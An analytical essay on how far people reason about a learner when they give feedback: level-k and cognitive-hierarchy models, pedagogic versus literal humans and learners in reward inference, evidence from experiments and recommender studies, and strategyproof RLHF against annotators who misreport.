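Level-0 players guess 50 on average and level-1 players guess 33.3, as in level-k. A level-2 player knows that level-1 players are 1.5 times as common as level-0 players, so she expects 40% of the others to be at level 0 and 60% at level 1. She therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and guesses 26.7. A level-3 player expects 28% of the others to be at level 0, 41% at level 1 and 31% at level 2.

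| Level | Share of players | Average she expects | Her guess | Guess of the same level in level-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | – | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 50 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 40 | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 35.9 | 23.9 | 14.8 |

The two models give the same guesses up to level 1 and differ from level 2 on. If the population has these shares and guesses, its average is about 33.5 and the winning number is about 22.3. In the cognitive hierarchy, level 3 guesses within 2 of the winning number, and higher levels come closer. Level-k players, by contrast, guess too low, and the error grows with each level, because they ignore the lowest-level players, who keep the average up. Camerer and colleagues therefore describe expectations in their model as increasingly rational and those in level-k as increasingly irrational. They concede that the level-k version fits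 data about as well.

Like level-k, the cognitive hierarchy gives a single prediction even in games with several equilibria, because every level looks only downwards.

### Noise and depth in one model

In the cognitive hierarchy model, players above level 0 never make mistakes, whereas in a quantal response equilibrium everyone makes mistakes but predicts everyone else correctly. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) showed that both are special cases of a single model.

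Each player in it has her own β and chooses by the exponential rule. She knows how a player with any given β would behave, but she may be wrong about how common each β is. Restricting those beliefs gives the familiar models:

- If everyone knows the true distribution of β, the result is heterogeneous QRE. If, in addition, all players have the same β, it is ordinary logit QRE.
- If each player can imagine others only up to some limit, which rises with her own β, the result is truncated QRE. Below her limit she has the proportions right, and above it she thinks there is nobody.
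- To get from truncated QRE to the cognitive hierarchy, let β take only the values 0, γ, 2γ, 3γ and so on, with Poisson shares, and let each player imagine only the values below her own. A player with β = 0 chooses at random. A player with β = γ responds noisily to random players, and one with β = 2γ responds to a mixture of those two. As γ grows without limit, the noise disappears from every level except the lowest, and what remains is the cognitive hierarchy.

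Rogers and colleagues proved that this last step works for almost all finite games. The construction assumes that people who reason more deeply also choose more precisely. That may be true in laboratory games, but an annotator can rate very carefully without ever considering what the system will infer from her ratings.

They tested the models on 74 students at Caltech and UCLA, who each played 17 different games once. The table gives each model's negative log-likelihood. Lower is better, and random choice scores 1,329.

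| Model | Parameters fitted to each game separately | One setting for all games |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 1,103 | 1,239 |
| QRE | 1,134 | 1,192 |
| Heterogeneous QRE | 1,132 | 1,183 |
| Truncated QRE | 1,093 | 1,164 |

The cognitive hierarchy fits better than QRE when τ can vary between games, but worse when τ must stay the same. In one game, 63% of choices went to the equilibrium option, which no number of steps from random play reaches, so the cognitive hierarchy fit best with τ at 0, where it predicts random choice. Truncated QRE comes out ahead in both columns. Some of its advantage is automatic, because it contains the cognitive hierarchy as a limit and Rogers and colleagues scored the models on the same data they used to fit them. But the gap of 75 points in the second column is large for one extra parameter.

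The fitted depth, τ, also changed, from 0.53 in the cognitive hierarchy to 1.57 in truncated QRE, with one setting for all games. A model that allows only level-0 players to make mistakes must treat careless choices as shallow thinking, so it underestimates how deeply people think. A reward learner that left out noise would underestimate the people who train it in the same way.

### The block game with a mixed crowd

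In the block game, the strict cognitive hierarchy produces no teachers. Suppose the human wants goal B. Either placement earns her 1 on average if the learner responds at random, and 2 if it is a literal learner that makes no mistakes. She is therefore indifferent between the placements for any mixture of these learners, so she places her block at random however many steps of reasoning she takes, and "side" never becomes a strong sign of goal A.

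Some noise in the literal learner breaks the tie, as it did for level-k. When that learner's β is 1, H2 gains 0.44 by playing "top" when she wants B. If τ is 1.5 and she expects 40% of learners to respond at random, her gain falls to 0.26, which still favors "top". A model for this game therefore needs both a cognitive hierarchy and noise in the literal learner.

The mixture matters more on the learner's side. R3 assumes that everyone is H2. Suppose instead that a share *q* of people are pedagogic and always play "side" for A and "top" for B, while the rest are literal. Literal people also play "side" for A, but for B they choose each placement half the time. The chance of seeing "side" is then 1 under A and (1 − *q*)/2 under B. With a prior of 0.2 on A, the learner's belief in A after "side" is

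0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − *q*)/2) = 1 / (1 + 2(1 − *q*))

This equals 1/3 when nobody teaches and 1 when everybody does. It exceeds one half when *q* exceeds one half. The next table compares two learners. One follows the signal, answering "side" with side, and the other always completes B.

| Share who teach (*q*) | Belief in A after "side" | Average reward if the learner follows the signal | Average reward if it always builds B |
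|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |

In the discussion of QRE, the corresponding threshold was about 60%. It was higher because the people who weren't signalling placed the block almost at random even when they wanted A, whereas literal people never play "top" for A.

For other priors *b* on goal A, the learner should follow the signal when *q* exceeds (1 − 3*b*)/(1 − *b*). This means more than one person in seven must teach if the prior is 0.3, and more than three in four if it is 0.1. From a prior of 1/3 upwards, the literal reading already favours A, so the share of people who teach no longer matters. The less likely the learner thought A was, the more confident it must be in people's depth of reasoning before it follows a signal for A.

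A learner that meets the same person repeatedly can estimate her type. If it later finds out that she wanted B, a "side" in that round shows that she is literal, while a "top" doubles the odds that she teaches. One such "top" raises a 30% chance that she is a teacher to 46%, and a second raises it to 63%, which is enough for the learner to act on her next "side". With a stranger, the learner can use only its estimate of the population.

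### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues fitted τ to 24 groups that played the guessing contest. The mean estimate was 1.61 and the median 1.30. Across 60 estimates from other kinds of game, the median was 1.55, and the middle half fell between 0.98 and 2.21. They suggest 1.5 as an all-purpose guess for τ.

Estimates of τ vary widely around that guess. Among players of the guessing contest, τ was 3.7 for game theorists, 2.8 for stock-market portfolio managers, 1.6 for American high-school students, 1.0 for a group of chief executives and close to 0 for students at a community college. Raising the prize from $1 to $4 roughly doubled τ, though only 14 people played for the larger sum. Estimates also varied with the rules. In four versions of the contest from one earlier study, τ was 1.0 when the target was 0.7 of the average, and 0.1 or less when the multiplier was 0.9, 1.1 or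 1.3. Even with 50 or more people, the confidence interval for a single estimate is about one step wide.

Two of their side remarks bear on feedback. In signalling games, where one player has to infer what another knows from her choice, their unpublished estimates of τ were below 1, which they attribute to the extra mental work of updating beliefs. And in some games, people reasoned further when the experimenter first asked them what they thought others would do. A feedback form that asked annotators what the system would learn from their answer might therefore change that answer.

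The second experiment by Rogers and colleagues shows where people fail to make such inferences. Two players received different partial information about which of four states was true, and each decided whether to bet against the other. Nobody should bet without knowing the state, because the other player's willingness to bet is evidence that the bet favors them. Players who knew the state chose correctly about 95% of the time. But in one of the uncertain positions, players bet about 45% of the time, and betting declined only slowly over 25 rounds. People responded well to their own payoffs but inferred too little from the other player's choice. A human who teaches a reward learner by calculation has to predict this kind of inference.

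The best test of these models is Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison on held-out human play, across 142 two-player games and 13,863 choices. The strict cognitive hierarchy and level-k did about equally well, so whether a player considers all lower levels or only the one just below makes little difference by itself. Quantal level-k did better than both, but in the fitted version level-2 players had to believe that level-1 players were only about a third as sensitive to payoffs as level-1 players really were.

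Wright and Leyton-Brown suspected that quantal level-k was approximating a cognitive hierarchy, because a mixture of random and level-1 players looks, on average, like a careless level-1 player. They therefore built about thirty variants. In the simple models that predicted best, players respond to the whole mixture of levels below them and know how noisy it is. They recommend a Poisson cognitive hierarchy with noise, which predicted better than the five-parameter quantal level-k with only two parameters, τ and a β shared by all levels. Camerer and colleagues had reported that noise generally improves the fit only a little, but on this larger collection, adding β made the held-out choices about 10²⁰ times as likely as under the version without noise.

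Without noise, the best value of τ was between 0.70 and 0.76, about half the all-purpose guess. With noise, it was 1.12, and β was 0.20 with payoffs in cents, so an option worth 10 cents more was about seven times as likely to be chosen. A τ of 1.12 puts a third of the population at level 0. That share is much larger than most researchers assume, but it stayed about the same in every version with noise that was examined closely.

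These estimates allow a rough check on the block game. H2 is two steps above H0, so suppose that everyone who takes two or more steps teaches and everyone else is literal.

| Source of τ | τ | Share taking two or more steps |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose guess of Camerer and colleagues | 1.5 | 44% |
| Wright and Leyton-Brown, with noise | 1.12 | 31% |
| Wright and Leyton-Brown, without noise | 0.73 | 17% |

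All three shares are below one half, so a learner with a prior of 0.2 should keep building B. τ would have to be about 1.7 to change that. The calculation is reliable only if the analogy behind it holds, and showing a robot what one wants is much more familiar than playing an abstract game once against a stranger.

### Teachers and users

People who can't reason two steps in a betting game may still teach well, because they have separate habits for teaching. Ho and colleagues found that people training virtual dogs used a reward to mean "that was right", even though a learner that sought only rewards could exploit this. An earlier paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found the same pattern both with feedback on isolated actions and with a learner whose behaviour changed over time.

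Like H2, such a trainer picks feedback for what the learner will conclude from it, but she does so by following a convention, and she keeps to it even with a learner that doesn't share it. People seem to hold the same convention when they receive feedback. In *Punishment*, participants expected a punishment that carried a message but caused the offender no loss to work as well as one that imposed a loss. This is encouraging for a reward learner, which can adopt the convention and read praise as a message without assuming that the person has modelled its reasoning.

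The learner has to find out which convention its trainer uses. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) designed two algorithms that treat feedback as a message whose meaning depends on the trainer's strategy. If a trainer only corrects mistakes, for example, her silence is a form of approval, whereas silence from a trainer who only praises suggests disapproval. Two such trainers can have the same depth and the same β, so a learner that knew only those numbers would misread one of the trainers. Demonstrations also vary with their purpose, as Ho and colleagues found when people crossed the coloured grid.

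Recommender systems provide evidence from people who use a learning system every day. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, built a music player and recruited 750 people, of whom 657 remained in the analysis. Everyone listened for two five-minute sessions to songs drawn at random from the same pools, so participants' behaviour could not change what they heard. Only the instructions differed. Half the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the others thought the researchers were studying the general population's tastes. Before the second session, some were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, some that it would give more weight to listening time, and some were told nothing.

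Participants told that likes and dislikes counted used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those told that listening time counted. Expecting recommendations also changed almost everything Cen and colleagues measured. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants described steering the platforms they normally use. Some ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones, and others browsed in private mode or kept separate accounts for different moods.

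The effect of expecting recommendations is clearer evidence of planning ahead than the effect of hearing about the algorithm. A purely self-interested participant should care how the algorithm works only if she will receive its recommendations. Yet Cen and colleagues found no significant interaction between the two sets of instructions, so hearing about the algorithm had a similar effect whether or not people expected recommendations. They suggest that people may carry over strategic habits from other platforms. The participants who expected no recommendations also knew that the researchers were trying to learn from their behaviour, and may just have wanted to be understood.

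This study is the closest of these to ordinary feedback giving, and it suggests that something like H2 is common among users. A listener who skips a song she enjoys does so because she expects the learner to interpret her literally, as R1 does. Unlike H2, which predicts R1 correctly, these users acted on whatever they had heard about the algorithm, and a sentence of instructions changed their behaviour. Treiman, Ho and Kool found that most people declined to read how their data would train an AI, which suggests that many annotators will have heard nothing. The share *q* therefore depends partly on what the developer tells people.

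### Playing against a machine

How far a person reasons also depends on whom she thinks she is facing. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people chose lower numbers in the guessing contest against graduate students than against undergraduates. In Barak and Costa-Gomes's own experiment, run in April 2024, 72 students played the contest in groups of three with a target of 2/3 of the average, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude.

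The students' average guess fell from 29 against people to 23 against the language models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, and the share who chose 0, the equilibrium, rose from 4.2% to 15.3%. Of the eleven who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to it. Four instead expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players would share the prize.

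Every student faced the human opponents first, so some of the drop may come from practice. Without the one session in which the human version of this contest was the first task, the difference in averages shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer statistically significant. The rise in zeros in the remaining sessions, from 5.6% to 16.7%, is suggestive but also not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives moderate evidence that some people reason further against a machine, and weak evidence that the average person does.

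The students who expected the models to reason deeply were wrong about these two, which both chose 50. The mistake did not hurt them, because any number below 50 wins in a group of three when the other two guesses are 50. Current models are far more capable than those two, and people's expectations will have changed with them. One hypothesis in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) is that larger models reason at greater depth and eventually play closer to equilibrium than people do. If so, the belief that models reason many steps ahead may become accurate.

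Players in the guessing contest compete with each other and don't try to be understood, so the contest shows what people expect of a machine but not how they would teach one. That expectation would matter a great deal in the block game. A human who wants B and expects the literal learner R1, with β = 1, gains 0.44 by playing "top" rather than "side". If she expects the pragmatic learner R3, she gains 2, because R3 would take "side" as a request for A. If her own β is 1, this raises the chance that she plays "top" from 61% to 88%. If she wants A, "side" earns her 0.92 more than "top" against R1 (0.68 compared with −0.24) and 2 more against R3, so the chance that she plays "side" rises from 71% to 88%. For a learner that knows she expects R1, the belief in A after "side" is 0.2 × 0.71 / (0.2 × 0.71 + 0.8 × 0.39), or 0.31. For one that knows she expects R3, it is 0.2 × 0.88 / (0.2 × 0.88 + 0.8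 × 0.12), or 0.65, which is enough for the learner to build A, even though her β is still 1.

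## When the learner assumes the wrong depth

A learner paired with an unfamiliar human has to guess how deeply she reasons, and it will sometimes guess wrong. The literal learner, R1, may face a pedagogic human, H2, or the pragmatic learner, R3, may face a literal human, H0. Milli and Dragan proved that R3 and H0 never get more reward together than R1 and H2 in any task where both players want the same thing.

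Their grass example shows why. When a pedagogic human keeps to the pavement, she means that the grass is forbidden, but R1's belief in this rises to only 2/3. Further demonstrations can raise that belief, which reaches 8/9 after three walks on the pavement. A literal human who may walk on the grass still takes the pavement half the time, and when she does, R3 wrongly becomes certain that the grass is forbidden. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero, so no later demonstration will correct R3 unless it also allows for human error.

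### The ranking and its proof

Let U(H, R) be the average payoff when the human follows policy H and the learner follows policy R, with each goal weighted by its prior probability. The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the learner's inference. The ranking is

U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3)

Each inequality follows from the definition of one player:

- U(H2, R3) ≥ U(H2, R1), because R3 is the best response to H2, so no other learner does better with her.
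- U(H2, R1) ≥ U(H0, R1), because H2 chooses her feedback for its effect on R1 and does at least as well with R1 as H0 does.
- U(H0, R1) ≥ U(H0, R3), because R1 is the best response to H0.

The proof makes weaker assumptions about the human than about the learner. H2 can be noisy or make systematic mistakes, provided that R1 still does no worse with her than with H0. The same argument applies at higher levels, so R3 facing H4 never does worse than R5 facing H2.

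The ranking also holds in the block game. The table assumes a prior of 0.2 on goal A and fully rational play. When H2's options tie under goal B, she picks the one that would be better if R1 occasionally erred.

| Pair | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2 and R3 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| H2 and R1 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| H0 and R1 | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| H0 and R3 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

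The two pairs with R1 earn the same reward because R1 builds B whatever the human does, so H2's teaching has no effect. R3 loses reward with H0 because a literal human who wants B plays "side" half the time, and R3 then builds A.

A designer choosing between R1 and R3 needs to know not only how the four payoffs rank but also how far apart they are and what fraction of people teach. In the block game, R3 gains as much over R1 with a pedagogic human as it loses with a literal one, so the threshold found earlier was one half. If the gain were nine times the loss, the threshold would be one tenth.

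The proof also assumes that the learner's prior is correct. Suppose people want A in a share *p* of games, while the learner still assumes that share is 0.2. With literal humans, R1 then earns 2(1 − *p*) on average and R3 earns 1 + *p*. Once *p* is above 1/3, R3 does better even with people who never teach. R1 is the best response to H0 only for the prior it was built with, and in this game it relies on that prior more than R3 does.

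### A test with people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations that Ho, Littman and colleagues had collected on their grid of coloured tiles. The 60 participants came from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They earned 10 points for reaching the goal. Each of the three tile colours was either safe, with no penalty, or dangerous, with a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants knew which colours were dangerous and received two cents per point.

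In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the teaching condition, they also earned the points scored by another person, who would watch their demonstration and then cross a different grid.

The two learners began with equal odds on the eight rewards, updated their beliefs after every move, and finally guessed the most probable reward. R1 assumed a noisy human who cared only about the points. R3 assumed a noisy human who also gained from informing R1. At each step, this simulated teacher received

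task reward + κ × (rise in R1's belief in the true reward)

where κ sets how much she cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan took the values of κ and the noise from earlier research, which had chosen them to match these same demonstrations.

As the theory predicts, R3 was significantly less accurate with literal participants than R1 was with teaching participants. Surprisingly, R1 was also slightly more accurate than R3 with teaching participants, which contradicts the first inequality. Milli and Dragan take this to imply that the learner should be literal whichever kind of person it faces. But this second difference was not statistically significant, so the data show no benefit from the pragmatic assumption but don't establish that it did harm.

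Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated humans who followed the models exactly. R3 then did better than R1 with the simulated teachers, as the proof requires, so the real teachers must have differed from the model of teaching.

One possible difference is that some people in the teaching condition weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fitted each participant better. The literal model did for 89.7% of people in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model did for only 70.0% of those in the teaching condition. They then simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest were literal. R3's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while R1's hardly changed.

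They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two policies, taking each move from the pedagogic policy with probability α and from the literal one otherwise. When everyone shared the same α, 0.5 fitted best. Even an α of 0.01 or 0.99 fitted far better than either pure model, probably because each pure model gives almost no probability to a few moves that the other explains easily. When every simulated person had an α of 0.5, R3 was right 97% of the time. When each had the α that best fitted a real participant, R3's accuracy fell to 90%. Differences between people therefore reduced R3's accuracy more than a moderate amount of literal behaviour in everyone did.

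This explains only part of the result, because an R3 with 90% accuracy would still have beaten R1 in the simulations. The real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways that Milli and Dragan did not identify. They consider these departures the better reason to prefer a literal learner, since a designer can prepare for a known mixture of people but not for unknown departures.

The experiment is limited as evidence about AI systems because the participants believed they were teaching another person, they gave demonstrations rather than ratings, and the result concerns only one model of teaching. It is still a serious warning, since that model came from cognitive science and its settings came from the same data.

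### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan tried to repair R3 by giving it the mixture model, which predicted the demonstrations much better, but R3 became no more accurate.

A model of the human can predict feedback well without helping the learner infer the reward, because Bayes' rule depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of the same feedback under different rewards. If people tend to keep to the left of the grid whatever the reward, a model that captures this habit will predict their routes better but will not help the learner distinguish the rewards, and it can still get the ratios wrong.

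Milli and Dragan prove the point with a small example. There are two possible rewards, θ₁ and θ₂, which the learner considers equally likely, and three possible pieces of feedback. The data contain nine observations:

| | Feedback 1 | Feedback 2 | Feedback 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations when the reward is θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Observations when the reward is θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Both models' probabilities under θ₁ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
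| Model 1's probabilities under θ₂ | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2's probabilities under θ₂ | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it makes the nine observations four times as likely as model 2 does. For inference, feedback 1 always reveals θ₁ and feedback 3 always reveals θ₂, whichever model the learner uses. Only the three cases of feedback 2 are in doubt. Model 1 gives each reward a probability of 1/2 after feedback 2, so the probability it assigns to the correct rewards in all three cases is (1/2)³, or 0.125. Model 2 gives θ₁ a probability of 1/3 and θ₂ a probability of 2/3, which yields (1/3)(2/3)², or about 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inference. (The paper prints the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but its own probabilities give 2.)

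The example depends on a mismatch that Milli and Dragan do not discuss. The learner considers the rewards equally likely, but two thirds of the observations come from θ₂. If the learner's prior matched the data, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 would score 0.128, so model 1, the better predictor, would also be better at inference. Model 2 wins in the original example because its error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. The general point about ratios applies even without this coincidence, whenever every available model is somewhat wrong, as models of people always are.

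Milli and Dragan suggest fitting the human model directly to maximize the accuracy of the inferred rewards. This is harder to compute, because each update has to cover every possible reward. It also requires demonstrations for which the designer already knows the true reward.

### What a pragmatic learner offers in return

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac replied to this work in 2026. They argue that, "regardless of modeling accuracy", a pragmatic learner responds more to what people do and so gives them more control over the outcome.

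In the block game at a prior of 0.2, a person who wants A can't get it from R1 with any choice of block, whereas with R3 each shape has a block that produces it. A literal person who wants B will sometimes place her block at the side and get A, but she could have chosen "top" and got B. In the table of payoffs, R3's worst result for either goal is 1, even with a literal human, while R1's worst result is 0.

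The argument does not refute the ranking, which measures what people earn by behaving as they do, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac measure what people could achieve if they behaved differently. Which measure matters more depends on whether people can learn. Suppose a literal person plays many rounds with R3, wanting A in a fifth of them. She earns 1.2 per round until she notices that "side" produces A, and 2 per round after that. With R1 she would earn 1.6 per round however much she learned. She therefore earns more with R3 if she notices in the first half of the rounds. That seems likely for someone who uses a household robot every day, but an annotator who never sees what the system does with her ratings has no chance to learn.

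R1's resistance to building A also weakens over repeated rounds. If the person wants the same shape in every round and R1 keeps its belief between rounds, each "side" doubles the odds on A, from 1:4 to 1:2, 1:1, and 2:1, so R1 builds A from the third round on.

The phrase "regardless of modeling accuracy" is also too strong. R3 gives this control only if it assumes a human who acts on small advantages. When every player's β is 5, for example, R3 infers even less from "side" than R1 does. The claim holds in the limit of near-perfect rationality that the theorem covers, and the paper's tests did not involve people.

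Milli and Dragan also wanted people to be able to steer the learner. They suggest making learners easier to teach instead of more pragmatic, and wonder whether simpler learners might be better because they are easier to teach. In the grass example, one walk across the grass is enough to teach a simple learner that it is allowed, but in the block game at a low prior, a simple learner can't be taught in a single round. The reply shows that literal learners can have a serious fault that the ranking doesn't reflect, but it doesn't solve the problem of unpredictable teachers.

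### Inferring depth along with the reward

A learner could avoid choosing a depth in advance by estimating it from behaviour. Tian and colleagues did this for drivers. In their method, a driver's reward is a weighted sum of features for progress, comfort and safety, and the task is to find weights *w* for both drivers when neither the weights nor the levels are known. The algorithm works as follows:

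1. Start with arbitrary weights.
2. Compute how a driver at each level would behave with those weights. A level-0 driver treats other cars as stationary objects.
3. Go through the recorded moves and update the probability of each level by Bayes' rule.
4. Adjust the weights to make the recorded moves more likely, then return to step 2 until the weights stop changing.

The quantity that step 4 increases is, for each recorded interaction,

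Σ_k P(*k* | moves, *w*) log P(moves | *k*, *w*)

where *k* stands for a combination of levels, one for each driver. An explanation at a given level thus counts in proportion to how plausible that level currently looks. The weights and the levels depend on each other, so the search may stop at a solution that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated Pac-Man players and simulated drivers. The learned weights correlated strongly with the true ones. The researchers describe their comparison with other methods in these simulations as a sanity check, because the simulated players reasoned exactly as the algorithm assumed.

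The next experiment used recordings of real drivers merging into an occupied lane, with 30 interactions for training and 15 for testing. Of the two competing methods, one assumed that every driver reasons exactly one step, and the other fixed in advance which driver leads and which follows. Each method had to recreate the test interactions from the rewards it had learned.

| | Levels inferred | Everyone reasons one step | Fixed leader and follower |
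|---|---|---|---|
| Match with drivers' decisions to yield or not | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Average distance from the real trajectories | 10.86 | 17.38 | 24.02 |

In one recreated merge, the one-step method produced a deadlock in which both drivers initially tried to yield. The method that inferred levels reproduced the real sequence, in which the merging driver slowed slightly and then accelerated after seeing the other car slow down.

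These results are good evidence that allowing different depths helps predict traffic, although the test set is small and the gap between 0.93 and 0.73 may come from as few as three interactions. They are much weaker evidence that the method found the right rewards, because nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, and Milli and Dragan's example shows that better prediction doesn't always mean better inference. The learned weights do look sensible, since the driver who has to merge balances all three features and the driver with the right of way puts less weight on safety.

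The method also assumes that each driver's level stays constant during an interaction. Tian and colleagues noticed that drivers sometimes seem to start an interaction by competing to reason further than each other, which this assumption rules out. A feedback giver's depth could also change as she finds out how the learner responds.

Even a learner that notices how someone communicates may fail to act on it. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) had three language models build block structures from instructions by two simulated speakers. Both speakers sometimes left out a colour or a height. The pragmatic speaker did so only when the builder could infer the missing detail from the previous structure, while the "literal" speaker did so even when that inference would be wrong, as it was in 8 of her 12 incomplete instructions.

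When the models rated their own confidence on a four-point scale, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with the literal speaker and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.28 points less confident. For Claude Opus 4.5 the difference was only 0.1. In a second experiment, a correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and the builder could give up 5 points to ask one question. With the pragmatic speaker, the natural inference earned 10 points and asking first earned 5. With the literal speaker, the natural inference lost 3.3 points on average, so asking was much better.

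None of the models adjusted its questions well to the speaker. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions. Gemini asked each about 12, and Claude asked the pragmatic speaker 8.5 and the literal one 9.5. In an earlier version of the task, people who asked any questions did so in 27.5% of trials with the pragmatic speaker and 37.1% with the literal one, although they received no answers. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result shows that recognising a person's depth and responding to it are separate abilities.

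### Why behaviour may not reveal depth

Estimating depth becomes much harder when the learner must also estimate noise and reward, because different combinations can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a person plays the block game many times and may want a different shape each time. The learner never finds out which shape she wanted, and it doesn't know how often she wants A. It sees her play "side" in 60% of rounds. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

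| Assumed human | Share of rounds in which she wants A | Belief in A after "side" |
|---|---|---|
| Literal, makes no errors | 20% | 0.33 |
| Literal, β = 0.5 | 43% | 0.53 |
| Pedagogic, makes no errors | 60% | 1 |

A learner that accepts the first row should respond to "side" by building B. If it accepts either of the other two rows, it should build A. More rounds of the same kind won't help, since they only confirm the 60% figure.

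*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a formal definition of robustness to misspecification that applies to such cases. Let *f* be the human model that the learner assumes and *g* the way people really behave. Both map a reward to data. With enough data, the learner settles on a reward R_H that satisfies *f*(R_H) = *g*(R\*), where R\* is the true reward. The assumed model is robust if every reward that the learner could settle on is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. The literal model fails a test of this kind here. If the person is really pedagogic and wants A in 60% of rounds, a learner that assumes an error-free literal human will conclude that she wants it in 20%. The learner won't be able to detect the error from the fit, because its model will fit the data perfectly.

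It helps the learner to find out afterwards which shape the human wanted, but noise in her choices can still make her depth hard to infer. When R1's β is 1 and the human wants A, a pedagogic human with a β of 1 and a literal human with a β of 0.46 both play "side" 71% of the time. Their behaviour differs only in rounds where she wants B, when the literal human plays "side" 50% of the time and the pedagogic human 39%. A conventional statistical test would need well over a hundred such rounds to tell those rates apart reliably.

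In some games, even unlimited data from error-free players would not reveal their depth. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) points out that actions reveal depth only if each level acts differently. In its example, a simplified negotiation over a pool of items, a level-2 player makes the same proposal as a level-0 player whatever the items are worth to her. A designer who wants to measure depth therefore has to choose tasks in which players at different levels act differently.

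Another approach is to ask people what they expect. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) studies a prisoner's dilemma that continues for an unknown number of rounds, and finds that strategies alone cannot clearly distinguish levels of reasoning. The same strategy could also come from confusion, imitation or a wish for the best joint result. The paper therefore combines people's choices with data on their beliefs about the other player. For reward learning, this would mean asking annotators what they think the system will conclude from an answer, although asking may change how far they reason.

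### When the human wants something else

The middle step of the ranking's proof assumes that the human and the learner share a payoff. H2 chooses feedback that improves her own result, which improves the learner's result only if their payoffs match. If their interests conflict, a literal learner can do worse with a strategic human than with one who ignores the learner.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two annotators and two responses. Response *a* has half a unit of each of two features, and response *b* has three quarters of a unit of the first feature and none of the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second, so their true weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The system estimates both sets of weights from comparisons and picks the response with the highest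 total value.

| Weights that annotator 1 reports | Apparent total for *a* | Apparent total for *b* | System picks | True value to annotator 1 | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), which is honest | 1 | 0.75 | *a* | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | *b* | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Annotator 1 gains 0.25 by pretending to dislike the second feature, and annotator 2 loses 0.5 as a result. If U is the true total, it is 1 with honest annotators and a literal system, but 0.75 when annotator 1 is strategic, which reverses the middle inequality. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie also works against a method designed to protect the worst-off annotator.

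A system that expects more exaggeration could treat a report of (1, −1) as an exaggerated (1, 0) and pick *a*. That would be right for this annotator but wrong for one who really dislikes the second feature, since *a* would then be worth a total of 0.5 and *b* 0.75. Either misreading lowers the total by 0.25, so the literal reading is no longer safer. Once annotators knew about the correction, they would also have a reason to exaggerate further. Researchers therefore look for strategyproof methods, under which no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do.

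In the worst case, a single strategic annotator can destroy nearly all the value. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which response *a* benefits every annotator but one, and response *b* benefits only that one, by a tiny amount. Response *b* also has a large amount of a feature that nobody cares about. The annotator claims to care about that feature as strongly as the system allows, and the system picks *b*. The example is extreme because the other annotators' preferences are so weak that, combined, they only about equal the strongest preference one person can claim.

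Preventing all such gains can lead to worse outcomes, and the potential loss grows with the number of annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average value in the worst case, however much data the system has. With 10 annotators, that is at most a tenth.

The proof treats annotation as a vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that with three or more possible winners, the only strategyproof voting rules are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins. If rules can use chance, votes between two fixed options and random mixtures of such rules are also allowed. Suppose that every annotator has a different favourite, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others, while one compromise is worth almost 1 to everybody. The compromise has a total value of nearly *k*, but a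 dictatorship picks someone's favourite, whose total value is about 1. Votes between two fixed options don't help much, because with many options the compromise will rarely be one of the two.

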